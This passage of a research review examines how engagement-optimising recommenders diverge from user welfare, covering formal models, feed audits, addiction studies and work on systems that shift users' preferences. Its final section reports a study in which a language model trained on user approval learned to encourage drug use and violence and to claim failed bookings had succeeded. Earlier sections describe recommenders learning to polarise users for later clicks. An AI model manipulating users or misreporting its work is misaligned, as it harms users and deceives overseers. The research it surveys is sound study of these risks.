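Besbes and colleagues then dropped the assumption that the platform knows how tastes are distributed. They simulated a simpler rule, which shows both types for a fixed number of visits and then shows only the type the user chose more often. When fans were scarce enough, this rule again lowered engagement somewhat but raised utility, and the loss of engagement was very small when the platform was patient.

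### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

A feed affects many things that people care about, and no objective includes all of them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves what happens to those left out. Its model describes the world as a set of qualities, each of which a person wants more of. Limited resources restrict how much of everything there can be at once. A system receives an objective that includes some but not all of these qualities, and it keeps improving its score on that objective for as long as it can.

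Their first theorem is that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted quality ends up at the lowest level it can reach. To prove this, suppose the system has settled while an omitted quality is still above its minimum. The system could lower that quality slightly and use the freed resources to raise a quality that its objective includes. That would improve the objective, so the state was not final.

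Maximising engagement reduces the qualities that the objective omits because space on the screen and users' time are limited. Each extra quarrel in a feed takes the place of something else, and if the objective gives that other thing no weight, losing it does not lower the system's score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a recommender as their example. It has four qualities: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The squares make each further unit of a quality more expensive than the last, so raising one from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of the budget and raising it from 6 to 7 uses 13. The objective covers only revenue and engagement quality. If the feed starts out high on diversity and well-being, as a chronological feed might, optimisation could take this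 path:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Objective | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimising the incomplete objective raises total utility for the first half of the path but lowers it later. The last step has the worst trade-off, raising the objective by 1 per cent and lowering total utility by 12 per cent. An operator who checked the results early on would have good reason to think the objective was working.

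The loss in this example is limited because I have let no quality fall below zero.

The second theorem covers cases where an omitted quality can fall much further. If that quality's minimum value is low enough, total utility will eventually drop below any given level. This holds for every incomplete objective exactly when, for each level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns usually ensure this.

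Unlike the objective in the theorem, real engagement depends a little on a user's well-being, which affects whether she clicks and whether she comes back. The theorem applies fully only to qualities that don't affect behaviour, such as whether the diet videos are true when the man watching enjoys them either way.

The result also fails if someone intervenes. If the system can hold the omitted qualities constant, every gain in the objective is a real gain, but this requires tracking the qualities that were too hard to measure. People can also keep revising the objective to cover whatever matters most at the margin. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this improves the outcome as long as the system changes the world slowly between revisions and wastes nothing. Without the condition on waste, the only policy that is safe in the worst case is to switch the system off at once. Platforms do revise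 their weights often, but revising them to raise last month's metrics isn't the kind of correction the proof requires. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the paper among works on a different remedy, which is to limit how hard a system optimises a faulty objective and would mean stopping in the middle of the table.

### Users who affect one another

All of these models treat users either separately or as a single group. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) instead simulates a small society in which users influence each other. Each user is linked to several neighbours and plays a prisoner's dilemma with them. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Users tend to copy neighbours who are doing better. A user with a defecting neighbour may also ask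 the recommender for a new neighbour.

Carvalho trained some recommenders to maximise the number of such requests, as a stand-in for engagement, and others to maximise the final number of cooperators. In societies of 10, 100 and 500 users, the engagement maximisers left few cooperators. But in the society of 30, the best engagement maximiser ended with about half the users cooperating, which was high compared with the simple rules he had tested.

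The simulation's set-up makes a bad result likely, because users ask for a new neighbour only when they have a defector next to them. The engagement count is therefore close to a count of complaints, and a recommender that made everyone content would score zero. Some real engagement may work like this, but people also come back to a service because they liked a song. The simulation is better evidence that researchers can test objectives this way than that maximising engagement is harmful.

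Carvalho also let recommenders compete in societies of 1,000 users, who could copy the recommender of a better-off neighbour. He used simple rules instead of trained systems, with random suggestions standing in for the engagement maximiser. At the start, 10 per cent of users had a recommender that suggested cooperators and the rest had the random one. The random recommender's share fell from 90 to 44 per cent, and 47 per cent of users ended up cooperating, compared with 6 per cent when it was the only recommender. Competition also produced nearly six times as many requests, so in this case engagement and cooperation rose together.

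Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, combines several of these ideas without a formal model. She uses "functional misalignment" to mean that a system works as designed but optimises something other than what people want, need or value. She attributes this mismatch to three mechanisms.

Lerman first argues that quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and more consistent from person to person than considered judgements, which makes them easier to predict. A system that learns from behaviour will therefore mostly learn those reactions. In the two-selves model, moreish content wins only if the catalogue happens to offer it. If Lerman is right, the learning process itself also favours such content.

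Her second mechanism is the feedback loop between users and system, which can amplify small early differences. She cites the 2006 MusicLab experiment, in which participants chose among songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs got most of the downloads, but which ones varied between identical runs, and quality was a poor predictor of success. The experiment shows that luck can help a song succeed in such a loop. It provides little evidence about personalised feeds, because it used a simple popularity ranking, or about how listeners felt.

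The third mechanism is collective. A system that rewards strong reactions across millions of people can produce hostility between groups, even though nobody chose that result. Lerman's account is a hypothesis about how these parts fit together, and each link needs its own evidence. Her point about prediction is better supported because it also follows from the formal models. If the operator in the two-selves model can adjust only moreishness and predicts session length perfectly, it will choose the setting that leaves the user with nothing.

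### Does a longer horizon solve the problem?

One reply is that these failures come from maximising engagement over too short a period. People eventually abandon a service that doesn't benefit them, so a company that maximised engagement over ten years rather than one evening would have to look after its users.

The model of Besbes and colleagues largely supports this. They prove that showing only popular items maximises engagement if fans are rare enough, but how rare depends on the discount factor. Their assumptions imply that at a discount factor of 0.99, PEAR gets more engagement than the popular-only policy once about one user in 160 is a fan. At 0.999, one in 1,600 is enough. A patient platform would therefore explore out of self-interest, and its users would benefit, but a company that judges each change by an A/B test lasting a few weeks might never see the gain.

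A platform's patience helps the user less in the two-selves model. She leaves when she expects a visit to make her worse off, so a platform that wants to keep her for ten years must not let her utility fall below zero, but it has no reason to raise her utility any higher. In the first table, the platform would still choose a moreishness of 0.83, and she would spend ten years on visits that were worth nothing to her overall.

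That result assumes that all users are alike and so leave at the same moment. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform also track how many people use it. In their example, users differ in *W*, the value of their alternatives, which is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The span is 0.5, and value rises with moreishness from 1 towards 1.7. Session length among those who still visit keeps growing until almost nobody is left. But total viewing across the whole population peaks at a moreishness of about 0.4, and working through the formulas shows that average utility there is about 94 per cent of the best possible. People with good alternatives leave early, which gives the platform an early sign that moreishness is too high.

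Users with poorer alternatives leave too late to warn the platform. If *W* lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and everything else stays the same, total viewing peaks at a moreishness of about 0.86. At that point nobody has left, even though average utility is only 44 per cent of the best possible. These users are still better off than they would be without the feed, but the platform has little reason to raise their utility further. The threat of leaving gives the least protection to people with the poorest alternatives, such as a lonely person with nothing else to do in the evening.

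Both calculations assume that people correctly judge what a visit will do for them and that their tastes and alternatives stay the same. Kleinberg and colleagues note that habits may play a major role in overuse, and a recommender may also change what its users want.

Retention can also be a misleading measure of well-being when a service helps users by ending their need for it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an objective that gives some credit for steps towards a goal as well as for the goal itself. As a rough illustration, suppose that a dating app counts finding a partner as 100 and each evening of promising searches as 1, and that finding a partner keeps the user away for the next 1,000 evenings. Success then averages about 0.1 per evening and searching averages 1, so a system that maximises the long-run average will keep the user searching. Extending the horizon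 doesn't help, because the long absence after success lowers the average.

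## How far feeds depart from what users say they want

A modeller can assign a user's utility, but nobody can observe it directly in a real person. Researchers who study actual feeds therefore compare two kinds of evidence about what users want: revealed preferences, which an observer infers from choices such as clicking on a post, and stated preferences, which users report when asked. If engagement is a good proxy for benefit, a feed ranked by engagement should mostly contain posts that users say they want to see.

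### What Twitter users thought of their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues checked this in an audit of Twitter, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025). In February 2023 they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers then fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed, as a chronological feed would have shown. The comparison accounts for users' own choices, because someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets in either feed.

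Participants read both sets mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they reported the author's emotions, their own emotions, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also reported how they now felt about their political out-group (people on the other side of politics). The table gives the differences in standard deviations, based on how much the tweets in the chronological feed varied.

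| Measure | Engagement feed minus chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Author's hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
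| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.24 means that a random tweet from the engagement feed is more hostile than a random one from the chronological feed about 57 times in 100. For anger in political tweets, the figure is about 70 in 100.

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, by roughly 52 to 48 on the same measure, but they liked its political choices less than those in a chronological feed. The algorithm presumably did better with sport, jokes and hobbies. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the service with the engagement-based feed, so the feed increased the time they spent but only slightly increased their approval of what they saw.

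Milli and colleagues predicted that the engagement feed would leave readers happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms test their rankings by whether people come back. Readers reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and the audit captured each feed at a single moment. Rating some twenty tweets one by one also differs from scrolling, and participants may have tired of it. Readers' politics could have affected how they judged an author's tone, so the researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, judge the tweets, and its labels gave similar results.

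### Stated values and ideal feeds

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared X's feed with what its users say they value in life. The study recruited 715 active American users in September and October 2024. They filled in a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and installed an extension that collected their For You and Following feeds. The accounts they followed posted content that reflected their values. But according to Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with those values than posts that matched them.

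Epstein attributes the mismatch to people arguing with posts they object to. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that replies made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions, but they were where the clash with users' values showed up. A rare reaction can shape a feed if the formula gives it a large weight, as Twitter's did for replies. The study was observational, so it can't establish that the replies caused the mismatch.

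In an article for Fast Company Middle East, the researchers add that the amplified content was more than four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans. Democrats may reply more to posts they dislike, or X may carry more right-wing content. Epstein declined to choose between these explanations. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, acknowledged that predicted replies had been the largest cause of ragebait. By his own account, the extra weight X now gives to replies to friends' posts has cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

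In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), members of the same team let people choose the values they wanted a feed to promote and re-ranked the posts in their feeds to match. The new order had no correlation with the engagement order, which would also be true, on average, of a randomly shuffled feed.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) report a wider gap in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*. They studied twenty Americans aged 19 to 24. Each participant spent a minute reacting by instinct to a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts, then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much of such content an ideal feed should contain. Participants gave more coins to reliable sources but didn't engage with them any more than with unreliable ones.

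In interviews, the participants then arranged posts from a set of fifteen into an ideal news feed. Kim and colleagues compared each feed with the same posts sorted by their total engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled that order less than random feeds did, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. This is possible because a random feed puts some popular posts near the top by luck, while the participants deliberately moved them down or removed them.

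The participants designed feeds for one of three invented characters, such as a young activist, rather than for themselves. The engagement order was also the same for everyone, whereas a real feed is personalised. The study therefore doesn't show that young people's feeds are worse than random.

Kim and colleagues also excluded four people who showed no gap between coins and behaviour, because they wanted to study how people explain the gap and took it as known that the gap exists. People showed a gap if they engaged with low-quality news and then gave that kind of post one coin or none. This test was easy to meet, since anyone who spreads ten coins evenly over eight posts gives most of them only one.

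### Use that people try to limit

It is easy to say that one wants a better feed. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) instead examined what people do when they can limit their own use. The experiment ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. In one part, the researchers paid people to use social media less for a limited period. Use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that it is partly a habit. In the other part, people could set limits on their own future screen time, and use fell substantially.

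The limits are more revealing, because a person who sets one expects to want to scroll more tomorrow than she now thinks she should. Someone who always scrolled as much as she wished would have no reason to set a limit. These choices show the conflict between the impulsive and the reflective self in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues.

Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model of habit and self-control to these results. It implies that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use, or about 37 minutes a day for someone who spends two hours a day on these apps. They also found that people pay too little attention to how habits form and are only partly aware of their self-control problems, so real users are less well protected than the user in the two-selves model.

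The 31 per cent estimate depends on the model as well as the data, and the data come from a year when the pandemic had disrupted most people's routines. The estimate also covers everything that draws people to these apps, including messages from friends, so the share that ranking causes must be smaller, by an unknown amount. A recent policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, draws on the same experiment.

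### The case for trusting behaviour

An engineer who works on Netflix's recommender has objected to this line of criticism. The engineer argues that people would certainly prefer Netflix's or YouTube's recommendations to a random selection, so in that basic sense the systems are already aligned with their users. Beyond that, the engineer does not know how anyone would measure alignment, and without a measure nobody can tell whether a change has improved it.

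People also keep coming back. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) describes an experiment on X with nearly 5,000 participants, in which switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement. Netflix has a further defence, because it earns money from subscriptions rather than from each hour of viewing, and its customers can cancel. If it recommended the uplifting documentaries that people say they want instead of the crime shows they watch, and more of them cancelled, it would be odd to insist that the new recommendations served them better.

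The claim about random selections is surely right, and it doesn't conflict with Kim and colleagues' result, because their random feeds drew on fifteen posts that researchers had already picked. A random draw from YouTube would mostly contain videos that don't interest the viewer, many of them in languages she doesn't speak.

But beating a random selection is a weak test. In the first example from the two-selves model, a feed with a moreishness of 0.8 gave its user a fifth of the benefit she could have had, and she still rightly preferred it to no feed. A somewhat more demanding test is whether people are better off because the service exists. The usual way to find out is to ask how much they would have to be paid to give it up, and by that measure social media does well.

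### Paying for everyone to leave

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) argue in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that the price a student names for leaving Instagram on her own includes compensation for losing touch with friends who stay, which she would not need if they left too. The researchers therefore asked American college students about three situations, each lasting four weeks: leaving alone, leaving when the other participants at their university had also received an offer to leave, and having all participants leave together. Their main sample contained 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

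The students had a reason to answer honestly. A computer would draw an offer at random, and a selected student would receive that offer if it was at least as high as her price. A student who overstated her price could therefore miss a deal she wanted, and one who understated it could end up with a deal she didn't want.

| Average among users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
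| Payment needed if others also have an offer to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share willing to pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Let *u*(1, *X*) be a student's utility from using the app when a share *X* of the others use it, and *u*(0, *X*) her utility from staying off it. If nobody uses it, her utility is 0. Then

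value of the app to her, given that others use it = *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*)

value to her of the app's existence = *u*(1, *X*)

A user is in a trap when she would rather be on a platform than be the only one off it, but would prefer that nobody had it. For the average TikTok user, being on the app is worth $55 more than being the only one off it, but $24 less than being on a campus without it. Being the only one off it is therefore $79 worse for her than a campus without TikTok. Even with perfect self-control and no mistaken beliefs, she would open the app every day while wishing that it would go away.

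Returning to a platform does not prove that people benefit from it, because a choice reveals a preference only among the options a person has, and no student can choose a campus without TikTok. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users why they stayed, the most common reason was the fear of missing out. The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) lists entertainment, information and addiction among the other reasons.

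As a check, the researchers asked students the same questions about map and navigation apps, which should cause little fear of missing out. On average, students wanted those apps to exist, so the method does not produce a negative value for everything.

Users disagreed a good deal, which the averages do not show. The median TikTok user would pay $10 for everyone to leave the platform, while the median Instagram user would have to be paid $10 to accept this. 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and those who refused probably valued the apps more. Even so, 39 per cent of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram.

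The mass deactivation never took place, because it required two-thirds of the students at a university to sign up and no university reached that share. Many Instagram participants still answered as though the choice might be real, since on average they had put the chance of the deactivation happening at about 45 per cent.

Students who did leave together might also replace some of that time with other social apps. In later work with others, Bursztyn and Gentzkow found that people value rival social apps more under a collective TikTok ban than when only they leave TikTok. When groups of peers agreed to limit TikTok and Instagram, they spent more time on other social apps than people in earlier studies who deactivated individually.

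The experiment also provides little evidence about ranking. A chronological Instagram could trap people in the same way, because the trap comes from other users being on the platform.

### Can surveys be trusted more than clicks?

People answering a survey may describe who they would like to be, which psychologists call social desirability bias. Kim and colleagues asked people to design ideal feeds for invented characters, partly to reduce this bias. But this method can encourage another kind of idealisation, since few people would choose gossip for a stranger.

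Users' answers also depend on the question. Sixty per cent of TikTok users would pay for everyone on campus to leave the app for four weeks, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer to live in a world without it. For Instagram the figures were 46 and 57 per cent, so TikTok looks less welcome on the first question and Instagram on the second. The difference between a month without an app on campus and a world without it does not alone explain why the order reverses.

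The gap between feeds and stated preferences seems to widen when users are asked about things further removed from the feed. Twitter users who judged individual tweets slightly favoured the algorithm's choices. X users who described their general values had feeds that leaned against those values. Young adults who designed an ideal feed for a character produced an order that differed from the engagement ranking more than a random order would. These studies used different measures and samples, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it fits the suspicion that people give more idealised answers to abstract questions.

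Milli and colleagues provide some evidence that people's stated preferences are more than an attempt to look virtuous. For each participant, they built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person said they most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger than the engagement feed and left readers happier. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other. People who were only trying to look virtuous would presumably have rejected attacks on their opponents too.

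That result is a problem for replacing clicks with surveys, because it suggests that people sincerely want some of the content that critics of engagement ranking worry about. The feeds in Kim and colleagues' study kept a mix of political views, perhaps because the people who made them were thinking about what would be good for someone else. The pool of tweets was also small, and about half of it came from the engagement ranking, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to choose from.

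The evidence on time limits is harder to dismiss than statements alone, because people acted on their preferences. But if someone sets a limit at noon and clicks at midnight, both are her choices, so we can't decide between them just by trusting behaviour. Under Parfit's version of the desire theory, the limit takes priority if it reflects a wish that holds across her life as a whole. A hedonist would compare how she feels with and without the app, which researchers have studied by paying people to deactivate their accounts.

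All these comparisons treat the user's preferences as something the feed has to match, but the feed may also influence what users say they want. Milli and colleagues point out that people are more likely to follow accounts the algorithm has already shown them, so over time even a chronological feed partly reflects earlier recommendations.

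## How a recommender can change the person it serves

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a reason why the influence that Milli and colleagues describe might not be accidental. In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book on keeping AI systems under control, he argues that a system built to maximise clicks can get more of them either by finding items a user already likes or by changing her preferences so that her choices become easier to predict. Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably, so the system gains by moving people towards the extremes. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

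Predictability helps such a system only indirectly. A user who reliably clicks on a certain kind of item is valuable if the catalogue contains plenty of that kind, but one who predictably ignores everything is worthless to the system. The models discussed so far assume fixed tastes and address whether engagement tracks the user's benefit. If tastes can change, a system can also improve the match between the feed and the user by changing what the user likes.

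### Drift, selection and planning

Russell's claim could refer to three different processes, which need different evidence. One is drift, in which a feed changes people as a by-product. For example, someone who sees many cycling videos may take up cycling, whether or not this brings the service more clicks.

Selection happens when a company or an automated procedure compares several versions of a system and keeps the one with the best results. This process will favour a version that happens to change users in ways that improve its results, even if none of the versions is optimised for future outcomes.

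In planning, the system itself estimates how today's item will affect later clicks, and accepts fewer clicks now in exchange for more later.

A small example shows how they differ. A moderate user clicks on balanced items with probability 0.5 and on extreme ones with probability 0.3. Each extreme item she sees has a 0.5 chance of turning her, permanently, into someone who clicks on extreme items with probability 0.9. If the system shows only extreme items, the chance that she is still moderate when item *t* appears is 0.5^(*t* − 1), so she clicks on it with probability

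0.9 − 0.6 × 0.5^(*t* − 1)

Adding these up gives the expected total number of clicks:

| Items shown | Always balanced | Always extreme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.34 |

A learner that considers only the next click always shows her balanced items, because her chance of clicking is 0.5 for those and 0.3 for extreme ones. A system that plans over five items starts with extreme ones. If it can tell whether she has changed, it ends with a balanced item when she is still moderate. This yields 3.35 clicks, very slightly more than the results in the table.

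The one-step learner can still cause drift. If it picks an extreme item one time in ten to gather data, it will have changed about 23 per cent of moderate users after five items. It then shows those users extreme items because they now click on them.

Choosing between versions of a recommender by total clicks can favour this drift, even when neither version plans ahead. Suppose one version of the learner experiments with 10 per cent of its items and another with 30 per cent, and both switch to extreme items as soon as a user changes. Over five items, the first averages 2.60 clicks and changes 23 per cent of users, while the second averages 2.79 clicks and changes 56 per cent. A company that judged them by total clicks would keep the second version, which changes more people.

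### Selection without foresight

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) used simulations to study auto-induced distributional shift, their term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. A recommender can cause it by changing its users' interests or by changing who its users are. For example, a site full of inflammatory articles may drive moderate readers away. The remaining readers are easier to predict, so the system's accuracy rises even though no reader's interests have changed.

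Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would improve the system's performance, and "revealed" if the system would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training. In the five-item example, the incentive to change the user is present but not revealed, because a one-step learner wouldn't learn to change the user.

One test of this is a game in which an agent cooperates or defects each round against its own previous move. Defecting always gains the agent half a point in the current round but loses it a full point in the next. Always defecting therefore averages −0.5 points per round, compared with 0 for always cooperating. An agent that counts only the current round should defect, and ordinary learning algorithms did so.

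The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a learner at once and periodically replaces the worst-scoring 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent. In large populations, this selection often produced cooperation, a long-sighted behaviour, even though each learner's own objective still covered only the current round.

This happened even when the procedure replaced learners after every round. One likely explanation is that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so it receives the benefit of its earlier move, which makes its current move look better than it is. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error, made a similar error without any selection. It cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs, even though it was set to ignore the future. Giving a system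 a short horizon therefore doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which showing a reader an article increased her interest in its topic, and readers came back more often if the top article suited them. Population-based training predicted clicks better than ordinary training, but it also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. Once accuracy exceeded 60 per cent, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training at the same accuracy. The researchers built the influence on readers into the simulation, so the result is evidence about training methods and not about real readers.

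As a remedy, the researchers rotated the learners among copies of the environment, so that no learner could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked well in the simple game but not in the news simulation.

A/B tests resemble population-based training in that the company keeps whichever version scored best over several weeks with the same users. The company could reassign users to a different version every day, but this would also hide long-term benefits to them, such as those from showing niche items in Besbes and colleagues' model.

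### Incentives in a causal diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to tell in advance which variables a system could benefit from controlling. The method uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. For a recommender, arrows run from the choice of posts to both clicks and the user's opinions, and from those opinions to clicks.

A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if its decision can affect its expected utility through that variable. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the utility.

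In the five-item example, suppose the system shows a user one extreme item, then shows her whatever she is most likely to click on for the other four. The extreme item itself gets 0.2 fewer clicks on average than a balanced one would. But it changes the opinions of half of users, and a changed user makes 3.6 later clicks instead of 2.0, so the opinion changes add an average of 0.8 clicks per user. If the system's utility counted only the first click, it would have no incentive to change her opinions, though the item might still do so.

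Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of a user's original preferences, instead of for her real clicks. Changing her opinions then no longer increases the system's reward, and the 0.8 disappears. The model has to use her original preferences because otherwise the effect of earlier posts would get back into the reward.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) points out a drawback of this remedy. If a user became interested in politics on her own, a system that relied on an old model of her would still show her little political news.

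The diagrams don't show how strong an incentive is. A missing path rules the incentive out, but even a weak influence is drawn as an arrow.

Kasirzadeh and Evans use such diagrams to define user tampering, in which a recommender manipulates a user's opinions to gain more engagement later. To test whether a system does this, they imagine the same learning process in a world where recommendations don't affect later preferences. If the system would learn to recommend something different there, it is exploiting user tampering.

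Kasirzadeh and Evans then simulated a system that recommends 30 articles to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user, for example, starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on any other. Seeing an article from the opposing side raises a user's chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to 75 per cent. They based this rule loosely on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

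A recommender trained by Q-learning found a three-phase strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's politics. If she was left-wing, it then showed her mostly right-wing articles until halfway through the session. She seldom clicked on them, but they hardened her left-wing views. In the second half, it showed her mostly left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it showed centrists centrist articles because it could not polarise them. The same phases appeared with types of user that were not included in training.

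A much simpler policy did about as well. It recommended at random for the first ten items and then stuck to the source with the best record. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the learning process kept producing policies that tamper, even though a harmless policy of similar value was available. The result also suggests that a platform might lose little by ruling tampering out.

The strategy depends on the psychology Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed. If articles from the other side made people more moderate, showing those articles to a partisan would not help the same algorithm meet its objective.

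### A shift relative to what?

Friends, teachers and age all change what people want, so saying that a feed has shifted someone's preferences requires a comparison. In the five-item example, a feed of only extreme items changes 97 per cent of moderate users, and a feed of only balanced items changes none. If half the catalogue is extreme, random picks change 76 per cent. The balanced feed causes no shift relative to where users started, but it keeps many users moderate who would have changed with random picks. If only a tenth of the catalogue were extreme, random picks would change just 23 per cent.

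Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) use both baselines in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Their method is meant to let an operator estimate, before anyone uses a new recommender, how it would change people.

Preferences do not appear in logs, so the method assumes a rule linking them to choices, for example that people choose items more often the more they value them. A neural network then learns from past logs to infer a user's current preferences and predict her next choice. To test a new recommender, the researchers run it on a user simulated by this network, adding each simulated choice to her history before the next recommendation.

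Next, they evaluate the items she picks. Let *x*ₜ describe the item she picks at step *t*, and *u*ₜ her preferences at that time, so that the item's value to her is the product *u*ₜ · *x*ₜ. A standard recommender maximises only this value, whatever has happened to *u*ₜ. Carroll and colleagues add two further terms:

Σₜ (*u*ₜ · *x*ₜ + ν₁ *u*₀ · *x*ₜ + ν₂ *u*ₜʳⁿᵈ · *x*ₜ)

*u*₀ is her initial preferences, and *u*ₜʳⁿᵈ is the preferences she would have had by then with a random recommender. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ determine how much each baseline counts.

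Adding even the first of these extra terms can reverse a decision. In the five-item example, with click probability as the measure of value, the extreme feed scores 3.34 under the user's preferences at the time but only 1.5 under her initial ones. The balanced feed scores 2.5 under both. Adding the two scores with equal weights gives the balanced feed 5.0 and the extreme feed 4.84, so the recommender would choose the balanced feed.

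Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, who tended to adopt preferences that suited what the feed showed them. Users with certain preferences also chose less randomly, so the recommender could gain by shifting users towards those preferences. The table shows the average value of each recommender's items, measured by different preferences.

| Recommender | User's preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences after a random feed |
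|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender achieved the most engagement, but users as they were at the start would have placed almost no value on what it showed them. The one-step recommender shifted users in the same direction, though less far. Adding the penalty to the long-horizon recommender cut engagement by about 30 per cent, a substantial loss for a company.

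These figures assume full knowledge of how users change. When Carroll and colleagues estimated the shifts from logs instead, the method still ranked the recommenders correctly, but it overestimated the worst one's value by users' initial preferences, giving 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. An operator who relied on the estimates would have underestimated the shift.

Neither baseline separates good changes from bad ones. If a music service leads a listener to opera, she has moved away from her initial preferences, and she probably would not have found opera through random songs. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines the wider problem of serving people whose preferences the system can influence. It compares eight possible objectives for such a system and finds that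 each can either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

The problem is hardest for desire theories of well-being. Under these theories, a feed that gives people desires it can easily satisfy, and then satisfies them, could count as a great success. Parfit's version counts desires across a whole life, but a feed that changes someone at twenty also changes most of the desires being counted. A hedonist can avoid the problem by comparing how people feel under each feed.

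### Language models that learn from approval

A recommender picks from existing items, whereas a chatbot writes a new reply each time, which gives it many more ways to influence a user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a language model learns from its users' approval. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, talk to simulated users who gave its replies a thumbs up or down. They then trained the model on these ratings and repeated the cycle several times.

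Other language models played the users. The experiment used about 128,000 starting prompts in four settings: therapy-like conversations, travel and other bookings, advice on risky behaviour, and political questions. At first, the researchers assumed that every user would reward bad behaviour if it was pleasant in the short term. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement. It also learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had returned an error, because the users couldn't see it.

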